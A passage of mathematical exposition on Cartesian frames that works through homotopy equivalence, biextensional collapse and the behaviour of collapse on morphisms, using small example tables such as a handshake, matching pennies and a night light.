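The two rows differ in all four columns. The columns form two pairs of identical columns, and keeping one from each pair gives back the matching frame. An agent who chooses between the two interfaces is playing matching pennies, with her choice of interface in place of a coin.

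This does not happen in general. The umbrella frame has four different worlds in its four cells, so its only self-map is the identity, and the frame of its self-maps has a single row with the entries ur, us, nr and ns. That is the frame of the powerless bystander. For the morphisms from the umbrella frame to its two-handed version, the frame has two rows, and they are the same:

| | u, r | u, s | n, r | n, s |
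|---|---|---|---|---|
| **send u to the left hand** | ur | us | nr | ns |
| **send u to the right hand** | ur | us | nr | ns |

Garrabrant compares C⊸D to a football team D that is missing the player C. An option of C⊸D is a way of fitting that player into the team. The environment supplies the player's choice and the circumstances the team faces.

Duplicate options are a special case of homotopic morphisms. Let C be the bystander's frame over W, which has a single option, and one state for each world in W. As with ensurable sets, a morphism from C to D amounts to a choice of one of D's options, but here every option is allowed because C has a state for every world. The morphism's table is the row of the chosen option, so two of these morphisms are homotopic exactly when their options are duplicates. The frame of all these morphisms is D with different labels.

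### How far the comparison with topology goes

The word "homotopic" comes from topology. Two continuous maps from a space X to a space Y are homotopic if one can deform the first into the second through a family of maps, one for each number t from 0 to 1, that varies continuously with t. For example, one can slide and shrink a loop of string on an empty tabletop to a single point, but not if the loop goes around a post fixed to the table, unless one lifts or cuts the string.

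Garrabrant and colleagues explain the term "homotopic" by calling the mixed pair (g₀, h₁) a sort of "continuous deformation" from (g₀, h₀) to (g₁, h₁).

Much of the algebra does carry over from spaces to frames. In both subjects, being homotopic is an equivalence relation on maps, and it respects composition, so one can compose classes of maps using any member of each. (For frames, these classes correspond to morphisms between the tables that remain after deleting repeats.) In both, two objects are equivalent when there are maps in each direction whose composites are homotopic to the identities. A proof that uses only these facts works for both spaces and frames.

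The geometry does not carry over, because the definition for frames involves no path, no number t and no notion of continuity. The nearest thing to an intermediate stage is the mixed pair, which we reach by replacing h₀ with h₁ before replacing g₀ with g₁. We could add more stages by changing g₀ into g₁ one option at a time, and each would be a morphism because g₀(a) and g₁(a) always have the same row. But the definition does not require these stages, and the table of outcomes stays the same throughout.

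In topology, by contrast, a deformation can move points a long way. For example, shrinking a solid disc to its centre shows that the disc is homotopy equivalent to a single point. Homotopic morphisms of frames, however, agree on every world, so homotopy can merge only options or states that already had the same outcomes.

Topologists can also ask whether two deformations between the same maps can be deformed into each other. This question doesn't arise for frames, because the two morphisms already determine the mixed pair. The name "homotopic" suits how the relation behaves under composition, but a reader who pictures one morphism gradually turning into another will expect far too many frames to be equivalent.

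### Homotopy equivalence

Two frames C and D are homotopy equivalent, written C ≃ D, if some morphism φ from C to D and some morphism ψ back from D to C have round trips that are both homotopic to identities. The round trip ψ∘φ starts and ends at C, so we compare it with C's identity, and we compare φ∘ψ with D's.

If both round trips were equal to the identities, the functions in φ would have inverses, and C and D would be isomorphic. Homotopy equivalence is a weaker condition. With φ = (g, h) and ψ = (j, k), the round trip may send an option a of C to a different option j(g(a)), as long as the two have the same row. The same condition applies to the options of D. We need not check the states separately, because a round trip that sends every option to itself or a duplicate also sends every state to itself or a duplicate.

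The umbrella frame is homotopy equivalent to its two-handed version. The morphism φ sends u to the left hand and n to n, while ψ sends both hands to u and n to n. Both morphisms match each kind of weather with itself. Applying φ and then ψ gives the identity on the umbrella frame. Applying ψ and then φ sends the right hand to the left, and since the two hands are duplicates, this composite is homotopic to the identity on the two-handed frame. The frames are not isomorphic, because the umbrella frame has two options and the two-handed version has three.

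Homotopy equivalence is an equivalence relation on frames. The identity morphism in both directions gives C ≃ C, and exchanging φ and ψ turns a proof of C ≃ D into a proof of D ≃ C. For transitivity, suppose that φ₀ and ψ₀ make C₀ and C₁ equivalent, and that φ₁ and ψ₁ do the same for C₁ and C₂. The round trip from C₀ to C₂ and back is ψ₀∘ψ₁∘φ₁∘φ₀. Since ψ₁∘φ₁ is homotopic to the identity on C₁ and composition preserves homotopy, the round trip is homotopic to ψ₀∘φ₀, which is homotopic to the identity on C₀. The same argument works for the round trip that starts at C₂.

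Equivalent frames also have the same image. With φ = (g, h) and ψ = (j, k) as above, take any option a and any state e of C. Then

a·e = j(g(a))·e = g(a)⋆k(e).

The first equality holds because ψ∘φ is homotopic to the identity, and the second because ψ is a morphism. The world a·e therefore occurs in D, at row g(a) and column k(e). The same argument with the frames exchanged shows that every world of D occurs in C. So if a world occurs in only one of two frames, they are not equivalent, and we can check this without looking at any morphisms. The theorem about collapse will supply a full test, which is to delete all repeated rows and columns from both tables and see whether the results differ only in labels and order.

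### Two hands that have to meet

The existence of morphisms in both directions does not make two frames equivalent. The smallest example in *Additive Operations on Cartesian Frames* concerns a handshake. The agent and the environment can each offer a hand or hold back. If both offer, the result is w₁, and otherwise it is the default world w₀. Here is the handshake frame, H:

| H | hold back | offer |
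|---|---|---|
| **hold back** | w₀ | w₀ |
| **offer** | w₀ | w₁ |

Compare it with the frame O, which has one option, one state and the single entry w₀.

A morphism from H to O must send both of H's options to O's single option. Its backward function must send O's single state to a column of H that contains only w₀, and "hold back" is the only such column. So there is exactly one morphism from H to O. Garrabrant reads it as a promise from the environment to hold back, which leaves the agent in a frame where only w₀ can happen.

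A morphism from O to H has to send O's option to a row that contains only w₀, and "hold back" is again the only such row. Both of H's states have to go to O's only state, so there is exactly one morphism from O to H. Here Garrabrant reads O as H with a commitment from the agent to hold back. H's agent counts as stronger because she can either hold back or try for the handshake.

Now compose them. The round trip from O to H and back is the identity on O, since O has no other self-map. The round trip from H to O and back sends both options of H to "hold back", and both states to "hold back" as well. Its table is

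| H to O and back | hold back | offer |
|---|---|---|
| **hold back** | w₀ | w₀ |
| **offer** | w₀ | w₀ |

This differs from H only in the cell where both sides offer a hand, so the round trip is not homotopic to the identity on H. Since there is only one morphism in each direction, this is the only round trip from H through O, and H and O are not homotopy equivalent. This also follows from their images, since w₁ occurs in H but not in O.

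Yet the two agents can ensure the same subsets of {w₀, w₁}, namely {w₀} and {w₀, w₁}. The morphisms alone imply this, because if there is a morphism from one frame to another, every set ensurable in the first is also ensurable in the second. What the environments can ensure doesn't distinguish H from O either. Both frames are unchanged when we exchange rows and columns, so each environment can also ensure exactly these two sets.

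The frames differ because the handshake is possible in H but not in O. Neither the agent nor the environment can bring it about alone, so its possibility doesn't affect what either can guarantee. Ignoring this difference when comparing the frames would mean treating a missed opportunity for cooperation the same as having no opportunity.

The same test shows that the frame of the driver who is safe from rain is not equivalent to the frame of the driver who knows two roads and may meet rain. There are morphisms in both directions, so in that sense each driver can copy the other. But the only morphism from the frame without rain to the other sends both roads to the highway. The table of the round trip from either frame therefore contains only 5s, while both original tables also contain a 7. Both round trips fail the test here, whereas only one fails in the handshake case.

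### When even the images agree

One might hope that morphisms in both directions, together with equal images, would be enough. They are not. Suppose people can greet each other either with a handshake or with a bow, and that w₁ results only if both sides use the same greeting:

| G | hold back | offer a hand | bow |
|---|---|---|---|
| **hold back** | w₀ | w₀ | w₀ |
| **offer a hand** | w₀ | w₁ | w₀ |
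| **bow** | w₀ | w₀ | w₁ |

H and G have the same image, {w₀, w₁}, and their agents can ensure the same two sets. Morphisms that preserve more than the default world also exist in both directions. One from H to G sends each option to the one with the same description and matches G's state "bow" with H's state "hold back". The equation holds for the bow because the options reached in G, holding back and offering a hand, both yield w₀ when the environment bows. One from G to H sends the option "bow" to "hold back", leaves the other options as they are, and matches each state of H with the state of the same description in G. The equation holds for the option "bow" because in G it yields w₀ against both of the states used.

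The round trip from H to G and back is the identity on H, but the one from G to H and back replaces bowing with holding back, so its table has w₀ in the cell where G has two people bowing to each other.

No other choice of morphisms would make the round trip from G through H homotopic to the identity. H has only two options, so the round trip can send G's options to at most two different rows. It would have to send each of G's three options to a row with the same entries as its own, and G's three rows are all different. So the frames are not equivalent, even though the round trip from H through G leaves H unchanged.

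### Matching pennies against a bystander

Equal ensurable sets do not even guarantee morphisms in both directions. Compare the matching frame M with the single row R:

| R | different | same |
|---|---|---|
| **watch** | w₀ | w₁ |

R is the frame of someone who watches the coins but cannot influence them. In both frames every row contains both worlds, so neither agent can ensure anything except {w₀, w₁}, and the two frames have the same image.

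There are two morphisms from R to M. One sends "watch" to heads, and the other sends it to tails. Both exist because, for each state of M, R has a state that gives the same world as the chosen row. The first morphism, for example, matches M's state heads with "same" and its state tails with "different". The two morphisms are not homotopic, because their tables, (w₁ w₀) and (w₀ w₁), are different.

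There is no morphism from M to R. Such a morphism would have to send both heads and tails to "watch" and match R's state "different" with a column of M that gives w₀ for both options, but M has no such column. M and R are therefore not homotopy equivalent, since an equivalence needs a morphism in each direction.

The asymmetry arises because R's environment can ensure outcomes that M's environment cannot. In R, the environment can ensure w₀ by choosing "different" and w₁ by choosing "same", since the watcher cannot interfere. In M, the environment can ensure neither, because whichever side of its coin it chooses, the agent can make the coins match or differ. A morphism from M to R would become a morphism from R* to M* when we exchange rows and columns, so M's environment would be able to ensure everything that R's environment can. Since it cannot, no such morphism exists. M's agent can ensure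 no more than the watcher can, but she can prevent the environment from ensuring either world.

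## Collapse and equivalence, shown on two three-by-three frames

So far we have checked whether two frames are equivalent mostly by looking for morphisms between them. It is usually quicker to collapse both frames, by deleting duplicate rows and columns, and compare what is left.

Garrabrant's example is a pair of frames over the worlds w₀, w₁, w₂ and w₃, which we will call K and L:

| K | e₁ | e₂ | e₃ |
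|---|---|---|---|
| **a₁** | w₀ | w₁ | w₁ |
| **a₂** | w₂ | w₃ | w₃ |
| **a₃** | w₀ | w₁ | w₁ |

| L | f₁ | f₂ | f₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **b₁** | w₂ | w₃ | w₂ |
| **b₂** | w₀ | w₁ | w₀ |
| **b₃** | w₂ | w₃ | w₂ |

We can read the four worlds as those of the umbrella frame: umbrella and rain (w₀), umbrella and sun (w₁), no umbrella and rain (w₂), no umbrella and sun (w₃). In K, the agent can carry the umbrella in her left hand (a₁) or her right (a₃), or go without (a₂). There is one kind of rain (e₁), but a sunny day may be calm (e₂) or windy (e₃). In L, there is one way to carry the umbrella (b₂), and the agent can go without it by leaving it at home (b₁) or lending it to a neighbour (b₃). The rain may be a drizzle (f₁) or a downpour (f₃), and there is one kind of sunny day (f₂).

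The two frames are not isomorphic. Renaming options and states doesn't change how often each world occurs, and w₁ occurs four times in K but only once in L.

To collapse K, we first delete row a₃, which repeats a₁:

| | e₁ | e₂ | e₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a₁** | w₀ | w₁ | w₁ |
| **a₂** | w₂ | w₃ | w₃ |

Then we delete column e₃, which repeats e₂:

| | e₁ | e₂ |
|---|---|---|
| **a₁** | w₀ | w₁ |
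| **a₂** | w₂ | w₃ |

This table has no repeats, and it is the umbrella frame with different labels. In L, row b₃ repeats b₁ and column f₃ repeats f₁. Deleting both leaves

| | f₁ | f₂ |
|---|---|---|
| **b₁** | w₂ | w₃ |
| **b₂** | w₀ | w₁ |

If we write row b₂ above row b₁, this is the table we got from K. We can also get from K to L by reversing the process. Duplicating the row (w₂ w₃) and the column containing w₀ and w₂ in the two-by-two table gives L, up to labels and order.

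### Merging duplicates

The formal definition merges duplicates instead of deleting them, so we don't have to choose between keeping a₁ and keeping a₃. For two options a and a′ of a frame C = (A, E, ·), we write a ~ a′ if a·e = a′·e for every e in E. For two states e and e′, we write e ~ e′ if a·e = a·e′ for every a in A. The duplicate class of a, written â, is the set of all options with the same row as a. The duplicate class of e, written ê, is the set of all states with the same column as e. We write Â and Ê for the sets of these classes.

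The option classes of K are {a₁, a₃} and {a₂}, and its state classes are {e₁} and {e₂, e₃}.

The collapse of C is the frame Ĉ = (Â, Ê, •), where â • ê = a·e. This rule finds the world for two classes by picking a member of each, so we need to show that the choice of members makes no difference. Suppose a ~ a′ and e ~ e′. Then

a·e = a′·e = a′·e′.

The first equality holds because a and a′ have the same row, and the second because e and e′ have the same column. So Ĉ is well defined.

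In K, for example, the classes {a₁, a₃} and {e₂, e₃} meet in a block of four cells, all containing w₁. The other three pairs of classes meet in a block of two cells containing w₀, a block of one cell containing w₂, and a block of two cells containing w₃. The collapse has one cell for each of these four blocks.

A frame is biextensional if it has no repeated rows or columns, so every duplicate class has a single member. K and L are not biextensional, but the two-by-two tables we reduced them to are.

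### Why one pass is enough

Deleting only repeated columns can't make two different rows equal. Deleting any other column might, because it shortens every row. We would then have to check the rows again, and deleting repeated rows could create new repeats among the columns, and so on.

Suppose rows a and a′ differ in column e, and we delete e because it repeats a column e′ that we keep. Then

a·e′ = a·e ≠ a′·e = a′·e′,

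so the two rows still differ in column e′. In K, rows a₁ and a₂ differ in column e₃, where one has w₁ and the other w₃. Deleting e₃ does not hide this difference, because column e₂ contains the same two worlds.

Rows that were equal before we deleted the column also stay equal. So deleting repeated columns doesn't change which options are duplicates of each other, and deleting repeated rows doesn't change which states are. One pass over the rows and one over the columns, in either order, will therefore remove all the repeats, so Ĉ is always biextensional. *Big Toy Models* (2009), which represents physical systems as Chu spaces, states half of this result, that merging the repeated rows of a table with no repeated columns gives a biextensional table.

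The argument fails for columns that are not repeats. The handshake frame H, with rows (w₀ w₀) and (w₀ w₁), has no repeats. If we delete the column in which the environment offers a hand, both rows become (w₀), so two different options become duplicates. This deletion changes the situation because the handshake is no longer possible.

Collapsing a frame a second time changes only the labels. If C is biextensional, every class has one member, and matching each option and state with its class gives an isomorphism between C and Ĉ. Conversely, a frame isomorphic to its collapse is biextensional, because renaming rows and columns cannot create repeats.

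### The older names

The terms come from the literature on Chu spaces. Vaughan Pratt calls a table separable if all its rows are different, extensional if all its columns are different, and biextensional if it is both. *Full completeness of the multiplicative linear logic of Chu spaces* (Devarajan, Hughes, Pratt and colleagues, 1999) defines the biextensional collapse as the result of identifying repeated rows and columns. The conditions seem to go back to Michael Barr, who used slightly different terms, according to *Properties preserved by classes of Chu transforms*. Some works, including that one, write "separated" instead of "separable".

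*Bifinite Chu Spaces* explains separability through topology. A topological space can be represented as a table with a row for each point and a column for each open set. Two rows are equal when their points lie in exactly the same open sets. The table is separable if no two rows are equal, and topologists call such a space T₀. Merging points with equal rows gives a T₀ space. The columns never repeat, because two open sets with the same points are the same set. Set theorists call this principle extensionality, and a table without repeated columns is likewise called extensional.

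### The equivalence theorem

Two frames are biextensionally equivalent if their collapses are isomorphic. The main theorem is that this relation coincides with homotopy equivalence:

C ≃ D exactly when Ĉ ≅ D̂.

Garrabrant and colleagues start from collapses and use homotopy only in the proofs in their appendices. Garrabrant had first started from homotopy and used collapse to give it a meaning. He considers homotopy easier to work with in category theory and collapse easier when looking at the tables.

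Two biextensional frames C and D are homotopy equivalent exactly when they are isomorphic. If they are isomorphic, the isomorphism and its inverse have round trips equal to the identities, so the frames are homotopy equivalent. For the converse, let φ = (g, h) from C to D and ψ = (j, k) from D to C be morphisms whose round trips are homotopic to the identities. The round trip from C sends each option a to j(g(a)), which has the same row as a. Since C has no repeated rows, j(g(a)) = a. By the same argument, g(j(b)) = b for every option b of D, so g and j are inverse to each other. The round trips also send each state to one with the same column. Since neither frame has repeated columns, h and k are inverse to each other as well, so (g, h) is an isomorphism.

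This argument needs both round trips. Garrabrant and colleagues conclude that g and j are bijections from j(g(a)) = a alone, but this shows only that g never sends two options to the same place and that j reaches every option of C. For example, the greeting frame G adds a bow to the frame H. Both frames are biextensional, and the round trip from H through G is the identity on H, but G has three options and H has two, so there is no bijection between them. Their result still holds because homotopy equivalence already assumes the second round trip, which supplies the rest of the proof.

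To show that every frame C is homotopy equivalent to its collapse Ĉ, we choose a representative from each duplicate class, which uses the axiom of choice if there are infinitely many classes. We define a morphism from C to Ĉ that sends each option to its class and each class of states to its representative. We define another from Ĉ to C that sends each class of options to its representative and each state to its class.

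The first is a morphism if â • ê = a·e′ for every option a and class ê, where e′ is the representative of ê. Both sides equal a·e because e′ ~ e. The second is a morphism if a′·e = â • ê for every class â and state e, where a′ is the representative of â. Both sides equal a·e because a′ ~ a.

The round trip from Ĉ sends each class to its representative and then back to the class, so it is the identity. The round trip from C sends each option to the representative of its class, which has the same row, so this round trip is homotopic to the identity. Therefore C ≃ Ĉ.

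The theorem follows by joining these equivalences. If C ≃ D, then

Ĉ ≃ C ≃ D ≃ D̂.

So Ĉ and D̂ are homotopy equivalent, and since both are biextensional, they are isomorphic. Conversely, if Ĉ ≅ D̂, then C ≃ Ĉ ≃ D̂ ≃ D.

The theorem makes some earlier comparisons immediate. H and G, for example, have no repeats and differ in size, so they are not equivalent.

The theorem also detects differences that other tests miss. Suppose we change one entry of K, so that a₃ and e₃ give w₀ instead of w₁:

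| K with one change | e₁ | e₂ | e₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a₁** | w₀ | w₁ | w₁ |
| **a₂** | w₂ | w₃ | w₃ |
| **a₃** | w₀ | w₁ | w₀ |

The image is still all four worlds. The agent can ensure the same sets as before, because row a₃ still contains exactly w₀ and w₁. The environment can too, because column e₃ now contains w₀, w₁ and w₃, and column e₂ already ensured that set. But the frames are not equivalent, because the new table has no repeated rows or columns, so its collapse has nine cells, whereas K's has four.

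### The same result through morphisms

To prove K ≃ L without collapsing, we need morphisms φ from K to L and ψ from L to K. Row a₁ of K contains only w₀ and w₁, and the only row of L with no other worlds is b₂, so φ must send a₁ to b₂. It must send a₃ there for the same reason. Row a₂ contains only w₂ and w₃, so it can go to b₁ or b₃. For the states, f₁ and f₃ must go to e₁, and f₂ can go to e₂ or e₃. Similar reasoning applies to ψ. The following table lists one choice for each morphism, along with the two round trips:

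| | Options | States |
|---|---|---|
| **φ, from K to L** | a₁ → b₂, a₂ → b₁, a₃ → b₂ | f₁ → e₁, f₂ → e₂, f₃ → e₁ |
| **ψ, from L to K** | b₁ → a₂, b₂ → a₁, b₃ → a₂ | e₁ → f₁, e₂ → f₂, e₃ → f₂ |
| **φ and then ψ** | a₁ → a₁, a₂ → a₂, a₃ → a₁ | e₁ → e₁, e₂ → e₂, e₃ → e₂ |
| **ψ and then φ** | b₁ → b₁, b₂ → b₂, b₃ → b₁ | f₁ → f₁, f₂ → f₂, f₃ → f₁ |

We still have to check the morphism equation in nine cells for each of φ and ψ. For φ, we write a row for each option of K and a column for each state of L:

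| φ | f₁ | f₂ | f₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a₁** | w₀ | w₁ | w₀ |
| **a₂** | w₂ | w₃ | w₂ |
| **a₃** | w₀ | w₁ | w₀ |

The rows are rows b₂, b₁ and b₂ of L, and the columns are columns e₁, e₂ and e₁ of K, as the definition of φ requires. For ψ, the options come from L and the states from K:

| ψ | e₁ | e₂ | e₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **b₁** | w₂ | w₃ | w₃ |
| **b₂** | w₀ | w₁ | w₁ |
| **b₃** | w₂ | w₃ | w₃ |

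Here the rows are those of a₂, a₁ and a₂ in K, and the columns are those of f₁, f₂ and f₂ in L, so both pairs of functions are morphisms.

The round trip from K sends a₃ to its duplicate a₁ and e₃ to its duplicate e₂, and leaves everything else fixed. In the umbrella example, the right hand becomes the left and a windy sunny day becomes a calm one, which doesn't change the resulting world. The round trip from L sends b₃ to its duplicate b₁ and f₃ to its duplicate f₁. Each round trip is homotopic to the identity on its frame, so K ≃ L.

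Choosing a₁ over a₃, and so on, made no difference. There are four morphisms in each direction, and all four have the same table, so any φ works with any ψ. But we had to find them among 27 × 27 = 729 pairs of functions in each direction, while collapse took only two deletions in each table and one swap of rows. We can also get morphisms through the collapses, by mapping K to its collapse, renaming the result as the collapse of L and mapping that to L.

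### What the collapse determines

A frame's collapse is the only biextensional frame equivalent to the original, up to relabelling, because equivalent biextensional frames are isomorphic. If we delete repeats instead of merging them, the labels depend on which copies we keep. From K we can keep a₁ or a₃, and e₂ or e₃, which gives four two-by-two tables with the same entries in the same places.

The collapse does not determine the frame we started from, but the only missing information is the number of copies of each row and column. For K and L, the numbers are:

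| | Copies in K | Copies in L |
|---|---|---|
| **row (w₀ w₁)** | 2 | 1 |
| **row (w₂ w₃)** | 1 | 2 |
| **column with w₀ and w₂** | 1 | 2 |
| **column with w₁ and w₃** | 2 | 1 |

In general, C and D are isomorphic exactly when some isomorphism between their collapses matches each duplicate class with one of the same size. Given such an isomorphism, pairing off the members of matching classes in any way gives a bijection between the options of C and D and another between their states. The morphism equation holds because the world in each cell depends only on the classes of its row and column. Conversely, an isomorphism from C to D sends duplicates to duplicates, so it matches whole classes, and matching classes have the same size.

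In both K and L, one row of the collapse occurs twice and the other once, and the same holds for the columns. But the row and column that occur twice in K occur only once in L. The collapse has a different world in each cell, so no relabelling can exchange its rows, and K and L are therefore not isomorphic. There are two choices for the repeated row and two for the repeated column, so exactly four three-by-three frames have this collapse up to isomorphism, including K and L.

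The matching frame M is more symmetrical. If we repeat its heads row, we get the rows (w₁ w₀), (w₁ w₀) and (w₀ w₁). If we repeat its tails row, we get (w₁ w₀), (w₀ w₁) and (w₀ w₁). These two frames are isomorphic because swapping the columns of the second gives the rows of the first in a different order. The double swap of M matches the repeated row of one frame with the repeated row of the other.

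### How much work it takes

Repeats are quick to remove, even from large tables. We number the worlds in any order and sort the rows as in a dictionary, by first entry, then second, and so on. This puts equal rows next to each other, and we keep one of each. We then do the same for the columns. For a table with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, sorting the rows takes about 10,000 comparisons, each of no more than 1,000 pairs of entries, so at most about ten million steps. The columns take at most about ten million more.

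It can be harder to tell whether two collapsed tables differ only in the order of their rows and columns. If each table has 20 rows and 20 columns, there are 20! × 20! ways to match them, or about 6 × 10³⁶. There are faster methods than trying every match, but the problem is as hard as graph isomorphism, the problem of deciding whether one graph can be turned into another by renaming its points. A graph here is a set of points, some pairs of which are joined by lines.

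We used a table of guests and quarrels to show that finding morphisms is hard. That table is the incidence matrix of a graph, with a point for each guest and a line for each quarrel. An isomorphism between two such tables matches the guests at one party one-to-one with the guests at another so that the quarrels correspond. King, Mixon and Waldron (2021) explain in *Testing isomorphism between tuples of subspaces* that comparing 0–1 tables up to the order of rows and columns becomes graph isomorphism when each column contains exactly two 1s and no two columns are equal.

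The tables must also have no repeated rows. Two guests have the same row if neither has quarrelled with anyone, or if they have quarrelled only with each other. To prevent this, we add to each party a boor who quarrels with everybody. If there were at least two guests before, all the rows are now different. Any two original guests differ because each has a separate quarrel with the boor, and the boor differs from each guest because the boor has also quarrelled with someone else.

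Adding the boors does not change whether the parties match. If the original parties match, we can also match the boors with each other. Conversely, suppose the larger parties match, but the first party's boor is matched with some other guest x at the second. Then x must also have quarrelled with everybody there, so we can swap x with the second party's boor without changing the pattern of quarrels. Removing the boors, now matched with each other, leaves a match between the original parties. So a fast test for equivalence of frames, even one that only handles frames over two worlds, would give a fast test for graph isomorphism.

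Kaser and Lemire, in *Attribute Value Reordering For Efficient Hybrid OLAP*, prove that deciding whether two 0–1 tables are the same apart from the order of their rows and columns is exactly as hard as graph isomorphism. They study databases in which this order affects how much storage the data takes up. To reduce the table problem to graph isomorphism, they turn each table into a graph with arrows from rows to columns. For the other direction, they use a table larger than the incidence matrix, built so that any matching has to reorder the rows and the columns in the same way. That table has no repeated rows or columns, so their proof also applies to collapsed frames.

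Kaser and Lemire note that no polynomial-time method for graph isomorphism is known, meaning one whose number of steps stays below a fixed power of the graph's size. But the problem is unlikely to be NP-complete. In 2015 László Babai announced a method that comes close to polynomial time. For a graph with n points, its number of steps is at most about n raised to a fixed power of log n, an exponent that grows slowly with n. Deciding whether there is a morphism from one frame to another is NP-complete, so it is probably harder than deciding whether two frames are equivalent.

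Many pairs of tables are easy to compare. If every world occurs exactly once in each collapsed table, as for K and L, the position of each world determines which rows and columns must match. When worlds repeat, counting can rule out a match. For example, if Bob has quarrelled with three guests at one party, and nobody at the other has quarrelled with more than two, the parties do not match. Tables are difficult to compare when a few worlds occur many times and such counts agree.

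We can also put the rows and columns in a standard order, so that isomorphic tables become identical. *Normal forms of convex lattice polytopes* (2013) does this for matrices of numbers by finding the largest rearrangement. The method sorts each row's entries in decreasing order and puts the largest resulting row first. It then repeats this for the remaining rows, allowing only column exchanges that leave the earlier rows unchanged. If several rows tie, it tries each and keeps the largest matrix. We can apply this to the collapses of K and L by ranking the worlds by their subscripts. In both tables the row with w₃ and w₂ comes first, with w₃ on the left, which fixes the column order. Both collapses become the table with rows (w₃ w₂) and (w₁ w₀).

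## What collapse does to morphisms, shown on a repeated column

Collapse acts on morphisms as well as on frames. To see how, take an agent who can switch a night light on or off in a room with no windows. The sky outside is clear or cloudy, which makes no difference to the room, and the only worlds are "lit" and "dark". We will call this frame N:

| N | clear | cloudy |
|---|---|---|
| **on** | lit | lit |
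| **off** | dark | dark |

Its collapse has a single state, which stands for both skies:

| N̂ | either sky |
|---|---|
| **on** | lit |
| **off** | dark |

A self-map of N must send on to on and off to off, because the two rows have no world in common. Its backward function can be any of the four functions from the two skies to themselves, because the columns are identical. So N has four self-maps. They all have N as their table, which makes them all homotopic. The same reasoning gives the other morphisms:

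| From | To | Morphisms | What the backward function does |
|---|---|---|---|
| N | N | 4 | sends each sky to either sky |
| N | N̂ | 2 | sends the single state to clear, or to cloudy |
| N̂ | N | 1 | sends both skies to the single state |
| N̂ | N̂ | 1 | fixes the single state |

Collapse therefore turns four self-maps into one.

### The induced morphism

Let (g, h) be a morphism from C = (A, E, ·) to D = (B, F, ⋆). We define a morphism (ĝ, ĥ) from Ĉ to D̂ that sends the class of an option a to the class of g(a), and the class of a state f to the class of h(f).

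We need to check that the result does not depend on which member of a class we use. If a and a′ are duplicates in C, then for every state f of D,

g(a)⋆f = a·h(f) = a′·h(f) = g(a′)⋆f,

so g(a) and g(a′) are duplicates in D. If f and f′ are duplicates in D, then for every option a of C,

a·h(f) = g(a)⋆f = g(a)⋆f′ = a·h(f′),

so h(f) and h(f′) are duplicates in C. The pair (ĝ, ĥ) satisfies the morphism equation because its two sides are the worlds g(a)⋆f and a·h(f), which are equal.

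This construction takes identities to identities and composites to composites, since it only replaces elements by their classes. A mapping of objects and arrows with these two properties is called a functor. *Big Toy Models* contains the argument for options. Manzouri (2018), in *The Double Category of Paired Dialgebras on the Chu Category*, gives it for both sides and concludes that collapse is a functor.

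### Homotopic morphisms as a single arrow

Two morphisms from C to D induce the same morphism from Ĉ to D̂ exactly when they are homotopic, that is, when they have the same table. The original table has the entry g(a)⋆f at a and f, and the induced morphism's table has the same entry at the classes of a and f. Two morphisms therefore have the same table exactly when the morphisms they induce do. Ĉ and D̂ have no duplicates, and morphisms between such frames are equal if they have the same table. *Big Toy Models* states this result for tables without repeated columns.

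Every morphism (p, q) from Ĉ to D̂ also arises in this way. We pick a representative from each class of D's options and from each class of C's states. Let g send a to the representative of p(â), and let h send f to the representative of q(f̂). Then, with • for the tables of both collapses,

g(a)⋆f = p(â)•f̂ = â•q(f̂) = a·h(f),

so (g, h) is a morphism, and it induces (p, q).

For finite frames, we can count the morphisms that induce (p, q). A morphism can send each option a of C to any member of the class p(â), and each state f of D to any member of q(f̂). These choices are independent, so the number of morphisms is the product of the sizes of these classes. For the self-maps of N, this gives 1 × 1 × 2 × 2 = 4. The same rule gives the four morphisms between the three-by-three frames K and L.

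We can form a category whose objects are all the frames over W and whose arrows are classes of homotopic morphisms. Composition is well defined because it respects homotopy. The arrows from C to D in this category correspond one for one to the morphisms from Ĉ to D̂, and every biextensional frame is isomorphic to its own collapse. These two properties make collapse an equivalence between this category and the category of biextensional frames.

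The equivalence theorem is then a special case. Two frames are isomorphic in the new category exactly when they are homotopy equivalent, and a functor that matches arrows one for one also matches isomorphisms.

Collapse loses some information about morphisms, including whether they are monic. A morphism φ is monic if φ∘α = φ∘β only when α = β. Manzouri proves that a morphism of frames is monic exactly when its forward function never sends two options to the same place and its backward function reaches every state. Neither morphism from N to N̂ is monic, because each one's backward function misses one of the two skies. For example, composing the morphism that picks the clear sky with the identity on N gives the same result as composing it with the self-map that sends both skies to clear. After collapse, this morphism becomes the identity on N̂, which is monic.

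### Does collapse have a universal property?

A reader of Garrabrant's post *Biextensional Equivalence* (2020) asked in the comments whether collapse has a universal property, that is, whether we can single out Ĉ by how morphisms between C and other frames pass through it. The reader's difficulty was that "one of the arrows is going the wrong way". Sending each element to its class gives functions from A to Â and from E to Ê. But a morphism from C to Ĉ needs a function from Ê to E, and a morphism from Ĉ to C needs one from Â to A.

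A reply suggested thinking of collapse as a reflector. Suppose we select some objects of a category and keep all the arrows between them. The selected objects are reflective if every object X has an arrow r to a selected object X′ such that every arrow from X to a selected object is r followed by exactly one arrow from X′. A reflector is the functor that takes each X to its X′. The selected objects are coreflective if the same holds with all the arrows reversed, so that X′ has an arrow into X and every arrow from a selected object to X passes through it in exactly one way.

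N shows that collapse is not a reflector in this sense. Let r be the morphism from N to N̂ that picks the clear sky. If r had the required property, the morphism that picks the cloudy sky would be r followed by a self-map of N̂. But the only self-map of N̂ is the identity, and r followed by the identity still picks the clear sky. Using the cloudy-sky morphism as r fails for the same reason. Another comment correctly pointed out that the definition requires r only to exist, not to be unique, but neither of the two candidates for r works.

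The two candidates also fail to be natural. A choice of a morphism from C to Ĉ for every frame C is natural if, for every morphism φ from C to D, going from C to Ĉ and then along the induced morphism to D̂ is the same as going along φ to D and then to D̂. Let φ be the self-map of N that swaps the two skies. It induces the identity on N̂, so naturality would require that swapping the skies and then applying the chosen morphism from N to N̂ gives that same morphism. But the swap turns the morphism that picks clear into the one that picks cloudy, and vice versa.

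Suppose the best approximation to N is some biextensional frame X other than N̂, with the morphism r = (g, h) from N to X. A morphism from any frame over {lit, dark} to N̂ is determined by choosing one of that frame's states, because the worlds in the chosen column determine where each option goes. Composing r with the morphism for a state x of X gives the morphism for the state h(x) of N. Every morphism from N to N̂ must be the composite of r with exactly one morphism from X to N̂, so h pairs the states of X one to one with the two skies.

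We can therefore call X's states clear and cloudy. Since X has no repeated columns, some option of X gives different worlds under the two skies. Suppose it gives lit under a clear sky and dark under a cloudy one (for the opposite case, exchange the skies in what follows). Now consider a night light with a sensor that can switch it on only under cloud:

| | clear | cloudy |
|---|---|---|
| **always on** | lit | lit |
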